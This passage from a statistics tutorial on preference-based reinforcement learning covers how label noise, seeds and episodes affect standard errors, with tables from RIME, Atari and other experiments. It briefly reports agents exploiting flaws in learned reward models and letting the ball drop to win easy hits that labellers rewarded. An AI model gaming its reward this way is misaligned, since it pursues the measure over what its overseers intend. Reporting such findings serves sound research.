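Which labels are wrong varies far more from run to run. If two runs sent the same 1,000 queries, only about ten pairs would have wrong labels in both. One run might mislabel several pairs that distinguish walking from falling, while another might mostly mislabel pairs that hardly matter. This variation adds to the spread between runs, and a standard error over runs includes it as long as each run draws its own errors.

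The average harm from label errors, however, doesn't add to the spread. Suppose the invented method from earlier achieved its mean return of 740 with error-free labels, and that flipping 10% of the labels lowers its return by 100 points on average. Its scores will then scatter around 640. With 100 runs and a standard deviation of 90, the standard error would be 9, but it would only describe the uncertainty about 640. That mean is the right estimate of how the method performs with a 10% error rate, though it is about 100 points too low as an estimate of what the method can do with accurate labels. Measuring the harm takes a second set of runs with an error-free teacher.

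Experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that error bars can be badly misleading. Their method, RIME, builds on PEBBLE and filters the labels, dropping those that conflict with the reward model's current predictions and reversing those to which the model assigns a probability below one in a thousand. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs, with the number of labels held constant for each task. The last two rows are success rates in per cent.

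| Task | Labels | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 909 ± 132 | 806 ± 162 | 493 ± 91 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 484 ± 166 | 400 ± 166 | 117 ± 24 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 92.2 ± 15.6 | 38.8 ± 33.8 |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 46.5 ± 43.9 | 41.2 ± 48.0 | 1.8 ± 3.1 |

On Quadruped, the standard error falls from about 74 at the lowest label error rate to about 11 at the highest, because nearly every run fails when the labels are worst. Button Press shows the opposite pattern, because nearly every run succeeds at the lowest error rate. The size of an error bar therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much label errors have reduced performance.

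More labels can offset some of the damage from flipped labels. With 30% flips on Walker, doubling the labels to 1,000 raised RIME's mean return from 493 to 741, still below the 909 it reached with 500 labels and 10% flips. The information limits suggest that making up for the higher flip rate would take about four and a half times as many labels, but this is only a rough guide because no real method uses all the information.

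### Mislabelling in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues compared human and simulated teachers on nine Atari games. Their agents first imitated an expert's demonstrations and then learned from preferences between 1.7-second clips. The contractors who labelled the clips made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time.

To measure the effect of these mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues repeated the training with a simulated teacher that mislabelled clips at various rates, using 6,800 labels per run. Error rates like the contractors' had little effect in most games, but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge, which rarely awards points. In most pairs of clips from such a game, neither clip contains any reward, so the teacher declares a tie. Nearly all the information comes from the few remaining labels, so each wrong one probably does more harm.

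The effect of a given error rate varies between experiments. The same 10% rate did more harm in B-Pref, where it often led to poor performance. This could be because the Atari agents also had demonstrations, used a loss function that allowed for errors, and had many more labels than B-Pref's locomotion agents, which had at most 2,000.

Noisy labels also made training less steady. Ibarz and colleagues saw an agent's true score sometimes drop temporarily while its predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Presumably the agent had found a flaw in the reward model and exploited it until new labels corrected it. If the final evaluation falls during such a drop, the run gets a lower score than it might have a little earlier or later.

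The simulated errors helped to separate mislabelling from differences in aim. Agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than those trained on simulated ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and random mistakes explain only part of the gap. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and their agents sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave them an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, which do not affect the game's score, and the agent became passive.

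Since the contractors pursued these aims consistently, repeating the experiment with the same people would probably produce the same odd behaviour, and a standard error over those runs would not reveal the problem. The results from human labels had no standard error, because each game had only one run with the full number of labels.

### Labels that mostly contradict the reward

Apparent error rates are much higher in Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked the human labels for two fixed datasets in which the hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the benchmark's reward 60% of the time in pen-human and 55% of the time in pen-cloned.

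Yang and colleagues treat all of these contradictions as noise. To test the effect of this much noise, they flipped a growing share of a simulated teacher's labels on the Quadruped tasks. Every method they tested there performed worse as the share approached 50%. They conclude that the quality of the human labels is the main limit on their method's performance in Adroit.

But random mistakes can't easily explain a rate above one half. Someone labelling clips without looking at them would contradict the reward about 50% of the time. Luck could account for a small excess, since 100 coin tosses produce 60 or more heads about 3% of the time. If the excess is too large to be luck, the labellers must have systematically preferred something that the benchmark's reward scores lower. Ibarz and colleagues found this sort of difference in Pong and Breakout.

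Some of the contradictions may also concern trivial differences. In the game Q\*bert, people who compared short clips didn't notice whether the agent had covered one tile or two, although the score depends on it. But over longer stretches of play, the reward learned from their labels still matched the score well. Disagreements about nearly equal clips count fully towards a figure like 60% but may do little harm. However, guessing on close pairs can only raise the rate to about 50%, so a difference in aim would still have to explain the rest.

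The performance of the trained agents doesn't settle how noisy the labels were. If 60% of the labels were independent flips, the factor $1-2e$ would be −0.2, and a reward model that fit the labels accurately would assign higher reward to the worse behaviour. Yet the method of Yang and colleagues scored 70.2 ± 9.8 on pen-human and 89.0 ± 10.1 on pen-cloned, while another method, LiRE, scored only 4.5 and 14.4. The labels might have been better than they looked, or the scores might have little to do with the labels, because agents trained on fixed datasets can do well with a wrong reward if they stay close to the recorded behaviour. Yang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on other tasks to avoid this problem, and their training on the pen tasks included an imitation term. It would be more direct to check whether the contradictions are concentrated in close pairs, and whether a second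 group of labellers gives the same answers.

In a smaller experiment by Cheng and colleagues, five students with no background in robotics labelled clips of the Hopper robot, knowing only that it was supposed to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task, yet RIME learned to perform consecutive backflips from 100 of these labels. If the contradictions had been uniform random flips, the 100 labels would have contained at most about 3 bits of information, enough to choose between eight reward functions, which seems too little to teach a backflip. Many of the contradictions were probably close calls where the answer hardly mattered, or reflected a reasonable view of what a backflip should look like.

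### Errors that depend on the segments

In the flip formula, $e$ is the same for every pair. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* replaces it with a function of the two segments, so a simulated teacher can make more errors on some kinds of pairs than on others. Experimenters can then hold the overall error rate constant and change only how the errors are distributed across pairs.

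The table compares four kinds of label noise, each with 30% of the labels wrong. Uniform noise flips labels at random. Similarity noise mostly affects pairs of similar segments, and torque noise affects pairs that differ in how forcefully the robot moves. On the three robot-arm tasks at the bottom of the table, torque noise uses the movement of the arm's tip instead of torque. Margin noise affects the pairs whose predicted rewards are closest. The learning method is RIME, and the figures are means and standard deviations of the final return over five runs.

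| Task | Uniform | Similarity | Torque | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 ± 177 | 517 ± 228 | 625 ± 94 | 498 ± 130 |
| HalfCheetah | 473 ± 83 | 381 ± 106 | 440 ± 86 | 182 ± 114 |
| Quadruped | 313 ± 194 | 214 ± 135 | 216 ± 70 | 195 ± 118 |
| Hammer | 2,391 ± 855 | 851 ± 478 | 1,476 ± 1,028 | 860 ± 387 |
| Button Press | 2,782 ± 499 | 1,306 ± 219 | 3,477 ± 275 | 865 ± 604 |
| Sweep Into | 1,718 ± 2,078 | 197 ± 86 | 3,897 ± 807 | 1,618 ± 978 |

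Different kinds of label noise can have very different effects at the same error rate. On HalfCheetah, Hammer and Button Press, margin noise was much more harmful than uniform noise, and the difference was large compared with the spread between runs. This makes sense because RIME filters labels by checking for conflicts with its reward model's predictions, and the model has no firm prediction on the pairs that margin noise mislabels. Torque noise was often less harmful than uniform noise, perhaps because its errors cluster on one recognisable kind of pair and are easier to filter out.

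The results for similarity noise are harder to explain. On Hammer, it cut the return to about a third of its value under uniform noise. The paper suggests that confusing two similar segments should do little damage because their rewards are usually similar too, which fits the results on Walker but not on Hammer.

The paper also counts how often its various kinds of structured noise led to a lower mean return than uniform noise. On the three locomotion tasks, this happened in 20 of 24 comparisons at a 10% error rate and 11 of 24 at 20%. These counts are weaker evidence than 24 independent comparisons would be, because the eight comparisons on each task all use the same five uniform-noise runs. On Quadruped at 10%, for example, uniform noise gave a mean return of 575 with a standard deviation of 270, or a standard error of about 121, and all eight alternatives had lower means. If those five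 runs had high returns by chance, all eight comparisons would be wrong in the same direction. For one kind of noise, the experimenters also tried several settings and apparently reported the most damaging one for each task, which biases the count further.

Vision-language models, which can compare images and answer in words, naturally make errors that depend on the segments being compared. In a test on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the smallest of three models gave wrong labels 45.8% of the time. The agent trained on its labels earned a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained on uniformly random errors at the same rate. Most of the model's errors were on nearly identical images, so its labels on clear-cut pairs were presumably much more accurate than the overall rate suggests. Uniform errors at that rate would leave even the clearest pair with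 only a 54% chance of a correct label. With the middle-sized model, which was wrong 7% of the time, uniform errors led to the better return, −22 compared with −158 for the model's own labels. The larger models had only one run each, so this reversal may be due to chance.

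## Combining label, seed and rollout noise into one standard error

Label errors, random initialisation and random episodes all affect the scores in a preference-based experiment, but averaging reduces their effects at different rates. If a researcher trains ten policies with different seeds on one label set and evaluates each over ten episodes, the overall mean averages over a hundred episodes and ten seeds but only one label set, and its standard error depends on all three numbers.

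### The variance of the overall mean

The calculation is simplest when labelling comes before training, as with a fixed collection of labelled segments. A researcher collects $K$ label sets, each with new segments and new answers, trains $S$ runs with different seeds on each label set, and evaluates each policy over $M$ episodes. Write $Y_{ksm}$ for the true return in episode $m$ of run $s$ on label set $k$. It has four parts:

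$$Y_{ksm} = \mu + a_k + b_{ks} + e_{ksm}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the method's mean true return over all possible label sets, seeds and episodes. The label effect $a_k$ is the difference between $\mu$ and the mean return of policies trained on label set $k$. The seed effect $b_{ks}$ is the difference between that mean and the average return of the policy trained with seed $s$, and $e_{ksm}$ is the difference between that policy's average return and its return in episode $m$.

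By the law of total variance, the variance of any quantity equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within groups. Grouping the returns by label set ($L$) and then by run ($R$) gives

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(E[Y|L])}_{V_L} + \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(E[Y|L,R]\,|\,L)]}_{V_S} + \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(Y|L,R)]}_{V_E}.$$

These three terms are the variance components for labels, seeds and episodes. The grand mean $\bar Y$ averages $K$ label effects, $KS$ seed effects and $KSM$ episode effects. Averaging $n$ independent values divides their variance by $n$, so

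$$\text{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{V_L}{K} + \frac{V_S}{KS} + \frac{V_E}{KSM},$$

and the standard error is the square root of this.

The formula assumes that the label sets are independent draws from one labelling process, that labels don't depend on the seed, that every run has its own seed, and that episodes are independent once the policy is fixed. It also assumes that every label set has the same number of runs and every run has the same number of episodes. The returns don't have to be normally distributed, and the variance between seeds can differ from one label set to another because $V_S$ is an average over label sets.

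### The same hundred episodes with different standard errors

In an invented example, the standard deviations are 8 for labels, 12 for seeds and 20 for episodes, so the variances are 64, 144 and 400. With one label set, ten runs and ten episodes per run,

$$\text{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{64}{1} + \frac{144}{10} + \frac{400}{100} = 64 + 14.4 + 4 = 82.4,$$

and the standard error is 9.1. A researcher who calculated it from the returns alone would typically get a much smaller number. The table compares the possible calculations and adds a second design, in which each of the ten runs has its own label set.

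| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One label set, ten runs | Standard deviation of all 100 returns, divided by √100 | 2.3 |
| One label set, ten runs | Standard deviation of the ten run scores, divided by √10 | 4.3 |
| One label set, ten runs | Formula with all three components | 9.1 |
| Ten label sets, one run each | Standard deviation of the ten run scores, divided by √10 | 5.0 |

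The standard error of 2.3 would be correct for a hundred runs on this label set with one episode from each. It is too small for ten runs, because the ten episodes from one policy all share that policy's seed effect. It is also wrong for the average of these ten particular policies, which has a standard error of 20/√100 = 2.0.

The standard error of 4.3 shows how precisely the experiment measures the method's average performance *on this label set*. If another researcher trains ten new seeds on the same labels, their mean should differ from the original by an amount consistent with 4.3. This may be all a reader wants to know if the label set is a standard benchmark.

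A researcher who plans to collect new labels needs the combined standard error of 9.1. More than three quarters of the variance comes from using a single label set, so adding seeds reduces the standard error very little. Even with a thousand seeds, it would still be slightly above 8.

The ten scores contain no information about the label variance. If this label set raises every policy's return by 8, the mean rises by 8 and the differences between the scores stay the same. The sample variance between label sets can't be computed either, because with only one label set its denominator is $K-1 = 0$. The 9.1 is available here only because the example specifies the label variance. A real researcher would have to collect more label sets or borrow an estimate from a similar experiment.

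With ten label sets, the variance is 6.4 + 14.4 + 4 = 24.8, which gives the standard error of 5.0. The number of runs and episodes is unchanged. The researcher also doesn't need to know the components, because each run's score now includes its own label effect, so the ordinary standard error over runs includes all three sources of noise.

This has an awkward consequence for anyone comparing error bars. Using fresh labels for each run makes the scores more scattered, with a standard deviation of 15.7 instead of 13.6, so the published error bar grows from 4.3 to 5.0. But the mean has become much more reliable, since its actual standard error has fallen from 9.1 to 5.0. Intermediate designs show the same pattern:

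| Label sets | Runs per label set | Actual standard error | Treating the ten runs as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

### Why extra runs stop helping

Another way to describe the problem is that runs on the same label set have correlated scores. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, make this argument about any source of variation that an experimenter holds fixed. If each of $n$ scores has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair has correlation $\rho$, then the variance of their mean is

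$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The left-hand term shrinks as the number of runs grows, but the right-hand term approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. In the example, a run score has a total variance of 64 + 144 + 40 = 248, and two runs on the same label set have a correlation of 64/248, or about 0.26. Ten such runs again give a variance of 82.4. Three runs with separate label sets would give almost the same variance, 248/3, or about 82.7. Four runs with separate label sets would give a lower variance than any number of runs on one label set.

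Bouthillier and colleagues found similar limits in experiments on five supervised learning tasks, including image classification and language understanding. Their ideal procedure repeated everything for each score, including the hyperparameter search. They compared it with faster procedures that ran the search only once. When they varied only the initial weights, as is common, up to a hundred training runs were equivalent to at most about two runs of the ideal procedure. When they also varied the data split and the other random parts of training, the runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. A hundred runs took 21 hours with the faster procedures and 1,070 hours with the ideal one.

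Bouthillier and colleagues also measured each source separately by varying it 200 times with the others fixed. Resampling the data produced the most variance, and random initialisation generally produced less than half as much. But resampling changed the test examples as well as the training examples, and they found that the limited size of the test set could explain most of the effect. In reinforcement learning, evaluation episodes play the role of test examples, and a simulator can supply as many as the researcher has time for. Their result is therefore good evidence that varying only the initial weights isn't enough, but it is weak evidence about the size of $V_L$ and doesn't show that label sets matter more than seeds in preference-based learning.

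### What a standard error is conditional on

A standard error calculated from the spread between runs is conditional on everything the runs share. Besides the label set, they usually share the task, the method's settings and the people who gave the labels. The SARA experiments described earlier trained eight seeds on the same human labels, so their spread measures how the method varies on those labels. This is useful to measure, but it does not show how much results would vary with a new group of labellers.

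Hyperparameter search is an easily overlooked source of variance. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the search 20 times with each of three common search methods and found that, on average, it caused about as much variance as the initial weights. A researcher who tunes a method once and then trains ten seeds has sampled this variance only once, just as using a single label set samples label noise only once.

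Shared evaluation conditions can have the same effect. Suppose every policy in the ten-label-set design starts its ten evaluation episodes from the same ten positions, and these positions cause all the variation between episodes and help or hinder every policy equally. The experiment then has ten random starting positions instead of a hundred, so the episode term is 400/10 = 40 instead of 4, and the actual standard error rises from 5.0 to 7.8. But the standard error calculated from the run scores falls to 4.6, because the starting positions shift every score by the same amount. Using common starting positions is sensible for comparing methods, but the absolute scores then describe performance from those positions.

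### Pseudo-replication

The calculation that produced 2.3 is an example of the pseudo-replication mentioned earlier. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) introduced the term and defined it as testing for a treatment effect with an error term that doesn't suit the hypothesis. The paper examined 176 ecological field experiments and found pseudo-replication in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

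One of his invented examples translates easily to label sets. One half of a field has an average of 52 beetles per square metre and the other has 50. An ecologist sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, then counts the beetles in several sample squares on each side. A test that treats the squares as independent replicates should give a false alarm 5% of the time, but it does so 9% of the time with ten squares per side, 42% with 100 and 88% with 300. Adding squares makes the test better at detecting the difference that existed between the halves before the spraying. If the ecologist instead sprays small plots chosen at random across the whole field, the false alarm rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

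Suppose two research groups test the same method under different names, each with its own label set and ten seeds. With the invented variances, a standard t-test on the run scores would show a significant difference about a third of the time. With 100 seeds per group, it would do so about three quarters of the time. Adding seeds makes the estimate of each label set's effect more precise, so the test more often detects the difference between label sets, which would be mistaken for a difference between methods.

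Pseudo-replication depends on the claim as well as the design. The same ten scores and the same 4.3 are fine for a claim about one label set but misleading for a claim about the method in general. Hurlbert objected to statistical tests that gave the conclusions of unreplicated experiments "an unmerited veneer of rigor". He didn't object to the experiments themselves, since replication is sometimes impossible or too expensive.

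Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, argues that the idea of pseudoreplication rests on misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomisation and statistical independence. In a later reply to a critic, Hurlbert himself points out that there are valid tests for certain experiments without replicated treatments. The dispute makes little difference to the label-set example, because the false alarm rates follow from the stated variances. A critic could reasonably deny that a particular study makes any claim about new label sets, but if it does make one, 4.3 is the wrong standard error for that claim.

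Hurlbert advises reducing each experimental unit to a single mean and analysing only those means. He considers this the simplest and least error-prone approach, and says more elaborate analyses are no better at detecting an effect. For a claim about new labels, the unit is the label set, so the researcher averages over episodes and runs to get one number per label set. The standard error is the standard deviation of these numbers divided by $\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of label sets.

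### Estimating the components with a nested design

To decide whether to spend more money on labels or on computing time, a researcher needs separate estimates of the variance components, because a single standard error combines them. Separate estimates require at least two label sets, with at least two runs on each.

In a nested design, every label set has its own seeds. Suppose a researcher collects six label sets, trains five runs on each, and evaluates every policy over ten episodes. Analysis of variance estimates the components by working upwards from the episodes and subtracting, at each level, the noise left over from the level below:

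1. The variance between episodes of the same policy averages 400. This is the estimate of $V_E$.
2. The variance between run scores on the same label set averages 184. Each score is a mean of ten episodes and still contains 400/10 = 40 of episode variance, so the estimate of $V_S$ is 144.
3. The variance between the six label-set means is 101. Each mean still contains 184/5 ≈ 37 of variance from its runs, so the estimate of $V_L$ is 64.

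The standard error of the grand mean is $\sqrt{101/6} \approx 4.1$, which follows from Hurlbert's advice without any subtraction.

I've chosen these numbers to match the true values, but real estimates of $V_L$ are much less accurate. If the label effects and run scores are roughly bell-shaped, the variance between six means would fall between about 17 and 259 in 95% of repetitions. Subtracting 37 gives an estimated label variance between −20 and 222. Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, so the estimated standard deviation could be anywhere from zero to 15 when the true value is 8. An estimate of zero means the experiment didn't detect a label effect, but labels may still matter.

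A mixed model can also estimate these components. It treats the label-set and run effects as random draws and finds the variances that best explain all the returns together. It is particularly useful when group sizes are unequal, for example because some runs crashed. It still needs enough label sets, and with only one it can't separate the label effect from the overall mean.

### Crossed designs and interactions

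In a crossed design, the researcher uses the same seeds with every label set. The researcher can then examine whether some seeds do well whatever the labels are, or whether a seed's effect depends on the labels.

Suppose there are two label sets and two seeds, with these scores:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Label set A | 800 | 600 |
| Label set B | 600 | 800 |

Both label sets average 700, and so do both seeds, so all the variation comes from the interaction between them. A researcher who looked only at label set A would conclude that seeds have a large effect, and one who looked only at seed 1 would conclude the same about labels. In each case the two scores have a variance of 20,000, which is 150% of the variance of all four. Bouthillier and colleagues similarly warn that the variances they measured one at a time don't add up to the total.

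With $V_{LS}$ for the interaction, the variance of the mean in a crossed design is

$$\text{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{V_L}{K} + \frac{V_S}{S} + \frac{V_{LS}}{KS} + \frac{V_E}{KSM}.$$

Here $V_S$ covers only the part of a seed's effect that stays the same across label sets. A nested design can't separate this part from the interaction, but a crossed design can. However, the crossed design estimates the mean less precisely if some seeds are consistently good or bad, because a 5 × 5 design uses only five seeds instead of 25.

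Decompositions of this kind are hard to find for rewards learned from preferences. The nearest equivalent is in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, where Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write reward functions as code. They trained agents with every combination of five reward functions and five seeds on four tasks. In DoorKey and KeyCorridor, an agent moves around a small grid and must handle keys and doors. Reacher is a simulated arm and Hopper is a one-legged robot. The table shows the estimated share of variance from each source, with 95% intervals in brackets.

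| Task | Reward function | Seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

With one run per combination, the remainder includes both the interaction and any other randomness. Only the DoorKey result is clear. On that task, a reward function presumably either led agents to the goal or didn't, whatever the seed. The other intervals are so wide that five new reward functions could easily change the ranking of the sources.

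Wang and colleagues had also tried to save compute by training ten seeds on one reward function and then ten reward functions with one seed. On the continuous-control tasks, this method estimated the variance from seeds at 124% to 440% of the total, which is impossible. They attribute this to relying on a single reward function and a single seed, the same problem as in the two-by-two example.

These percentages shouldn't be carried over to preference labels. A language model can write a completely useless reward function, while two label sets with hundreds of answers from the same teacher will probably lead to more similar rewards. Wang and colleagues also say that their findings don't extend to reinforcement learning from human feedback. But their crossed design would work just as well with label sets in place of reward functions, if the labels are collected before training.

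### Resampling in the same order as the experiment

The bootstrap estimates a standard error by recomputing the mean on data resampled with replacement. It gives a sensible answer only if the resampling imitates the way the experiment produced the data. For a nested design, the hierarchical bootstrap works as follows:

1. Draw $K$ label sets with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
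2. For each label set drawn, draw $S$ of its runs with replacement.
3. For each run drawn, draw $M$ of its episodes with replacement.
4. Average the resulting returns.

Repeating this several thousand times produces several thousand averages, and their standard deviation is the estimated standard error.

Resampling the hundred episodes individually in the one-label-set example would give about 2.3 again. The hierarchical bootstrap would give about 4.5. It can't reach 9.1 because step 1 draws the same label set every time.

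Researchers disagree about how many levels to resample. The clustered bootstrap stops after step 1 and keeps all the runs and episodes in each label set drawn. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which studies variation between copies of the language model BERT, recommends this for nested data. *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (Saravanan et al., 2020) uses the hierarchical version and tests it on simulated neural recordings. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with several texts by the same person, calls the hierarchical version the more conservative of the two.

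The invented experiment with six label sets shows why. Its correct standard error is 4.1. The hierarchical bootstrap gives about 4.5 because the label-set means already contain some noise from runs and episodes, and steps 2 and 3 add more. The clustered bootstrap gives about 3.7 because resampling six units gives only 5/6 of the correct variance. Both discrepancies are small compared with the error from resampling at the wrong level. The clustered bootstrap is also easy to correct by multiplying its standard error by $\sqrt{K/(K-1)}$.

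For crossed data, the program instead draws label sets and seeds separately and uses every combination of the two. *The MultiBERTs* does this with seeds and test examples, since every copy of the model answers the same test. One of its experiments compares two ways of reducing gender bias, with 25 copies of the model for each and a test covering 60 occupations. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005 for the difference, and resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so a difference that looked convincing when only the seeds were resampled was no longer significant.

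The same issue arises when a researcher averages over seeds before calculating an interval, because the interval then applies only to those seeds. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which trains models on data from individual residents and households, avoids this by resampling its five seeds along with the participants.

### When the agent's behaviour determines the labels

The three-component formula does not apply when the program collects labels during training, because changing the seed then changes the labels. A researcher cannot keep the same label set while changing the seed, so $V_L$ and $V_S$ no longer have separate meanings.

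Comparing a noisy teacher with a more accurate one doesn't give the label variance either. In the RIME experiments on the four-legged robot, the spread between runs shrank when more labels were flipped. If label noise added to seed noise, the extra flips would have to contribute a negative variance.

Researchers can estimate the standard error without separating the variance into its sources. If they repeat the entire procedure $N$ times, with new initial weights, exploration, queries and answers each time, the runs give $N$ independent scores. The standard deviation of these scores divided by $\sqrt N$ is a valid estimate of the standard error, however the sources interact.

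Runs can share more sources of error than the researcher intended. For example, a researcher may save the first labels, which compare segments from an untrained policy, and reuse them in every run, so that errors in them affect all the runs. A simulated teacher may also restart its random number generator from the same seed each time, and so reverse its answers at the same positions in the sequence of queries. This probably matters less, because the queries differ between runs, and it is easily avoided by giving the teacher a new seed for each run.

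Collecting fresh human labels for ten complete runs would take a contractor between five and 50 hours at the labelling rates of the 2017 experiments. If that is too much, a few complete runs may still be a better use of the budget than many seeds on one label set. With the invented variances, three complete runs are as precise as ten runs that share their labels, and the spread of the three scores includes the label variance. However, a confidence interval from three scores will be very wide.

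## Standard deviations, standard errors and confidence bands in published results

Papers usually report a result as a mean followed by a plus-minus sign and another number, or as a learning curve inside a shaded band. The number after the sign can be any of several quantities. The five invented runs from earlier, with returns of 590, 730, 770, 790 and 820, could appear in print in at least four ways:

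| Printed result | Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 740 ± 90 | Standard deviation | How far a single run tends to land from the average run |
| 740 ± 40 | Standard error | How far the mean of five runs tends to land from the method's true mean |
| 740 ± 79 | 1.96 standard errors | A range that would cover the true mean 95% of the time if the standard deviation were known exactly |
| 740 ± 112 | 95% t-interval | A range that covers the true mean in 95% of repetitions if the runs are independent and normally distributed |

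The longest bar is almost three times as long as the shortest, although all four describe the same data. The standard deviation describes single runs, so it is useful to someone who plans to train one agent and use it, while the other three are for readers who want to know a method's average performance.

Patterson and colleagues recommend a less common bar, the tolerance interval, to readers who care about individual agents. It is meant to contain a chosen share of all the agents a method could produce, say 90%, with a chosen confidence, say 95%. The calculation takes percentiles of the observed scores and widens them to allow for the limited number of runs. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, the range from the worst to the best of five runs contains 90% of possible agents with only 8% confidence, and reaching 95% confidence takes 46 runs. Patterson and colleagues used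 50 runs to draw tolerance bands for DQN on Mountain Car.

### Intervals from a few runs

The 95% t-interval introduced earlier is $\bar x \pm t\,s/\sqrt n$ for $n$ runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$. The multiplier $t$ is 4.303 for three runs, 2.776 for five, 2.262 for ten and 2.093 for twenty. The table gives the standard error and the half-width of this interval in units of $s$, along with how often two shorter bars cover the true mean if the scores are normally distributed.

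| Runs | Standard error | Half-width of 95% t-interval | Coverage of ±1 standard error | Coverage of ±1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 2.48 | 58% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 63% | 88% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 66% | 92% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 67% | 94% |

The familiar figures of 68% and 95% apply only when the standard deviation is known. With few runs, the scores sometimes happen to lie close together, which makes $s$ too small and the bar too short. To calculate the coverage, divide the error of the mean by the estimated standard error. The result follows Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. For five runs, the probability that a bar of $\pm c$ standard errors covers the true mean has a simple form:

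$$\frac{3u-u^3}{2}, \qquad u = \frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+4}}.$$

The coverage is 62.6% with $c=1$ ($u=0.447$) and 87.8% with $c=1.96$ ($u=0.700$).

Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors, which they compare to confidence intervals with low confidence. They think researchers should choose a confidence level and report that interval instead. They equate a standard-error bar from ten runs with a 50% interval, but the t-distribution gives 66%. Their advice still makes sense, because many readers will assume any bar around a mean is a 95% interval.

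Standard deviation bars can look more cautious than they are. They are longer than standard-error bars, but with six or fewer runs they are shorter than the 95% confidence interval for the mean. A bar of one standard deviation covers the true mean 77% of the time with three runs, 91% with five and 99% with ten, so it doesn't correspond to any fixed level of confidence. It also covers fewer future runs than people might expect. With five normally distributed scores, a sixth falls within one sample standard deviation of the mean only about 59% of the time.

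NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$ by default when it computes a standard deviation. This makes the result 11% smaller with five runs and 18% smaller with three. Papers rarely specify which formula they used, so the standard deviations they report are slightly ambiguous.

### When ten runs miss the true mean

The t-interval assumes roughly normal scores. Patterson and colleagues tested a case where this assumption fails, DQN on PuddleWorld, the small navigation task in which about 5% of runs end very badly. They calculated several kinds of interval from ten runs and compared them with the mean of 250 runs, which served as the true mean.

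All ten runs had gone well, so their mean was too high and their spread too small. Four of the intervals missed the true mean. Student's t-interval failed because the distribution has a long tail of bad runs, and the percentile bootstrap failed because it had too few runs to resample. A standard-error bar also missed, because it has the same centre as the t-interval and is shorter.

The real coverage of the interval is probably far below 95% on this task, because about 60% of samples of ten contain no failures. A single miss would be weak evidence of this, since a correct 95% interval also misses the true value one time in twenty.

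The sample Bernstein interval did cover the true mean. It assumes only that the scores are independent and lie in a known range. If that range has width $R$ and the interval should miss with probability at most $\alpha$, one common version is

$$\bar x \pm \left( s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{3R\ln(3/\alpha)}{n} \right).$$

The last term allows for rare, extreme scores that the sample may have missed. For a 95% interval from ten runs it equals $1.2R$, which is more than the range of possible scores, so this version of the interval includes every possible mean score. Reducing the term to 1% of the range takes about 1,230 runs.

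Patterson and colleagues found the same problem in practice. On PuddleWorld, the Bernstein interval covered most of the range of possible means. With it, they needed up to 1,000 runs to detect a difference between DQN and another algorithm, compared with 30 for the percentile bootstrap. Few preference-based experiments could do that many runs. At the labelling rates of the 2017 experiments, human teachers would need at least 500 hours to provide labels for 1,000 runs.

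The practical remedy was to add a moderate number of runs. On PuddleWorld, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and about 30 for an accurate mean. These numbers are specific to that task and not very safe even there, because if 5% of runs fail, 20 runs will include no failures 36% of the time, and 30 runs 21% of the time. Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims and that even 30 can be too few when the distribution is heavily skewed.

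### The bootstrap with three to five runs

The percentile bootstrap doesn't assume a normal distribution, which makes it attractive for reinforcement learning. To build a 95% interval, the program averages each resample of the run scores and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the averages.

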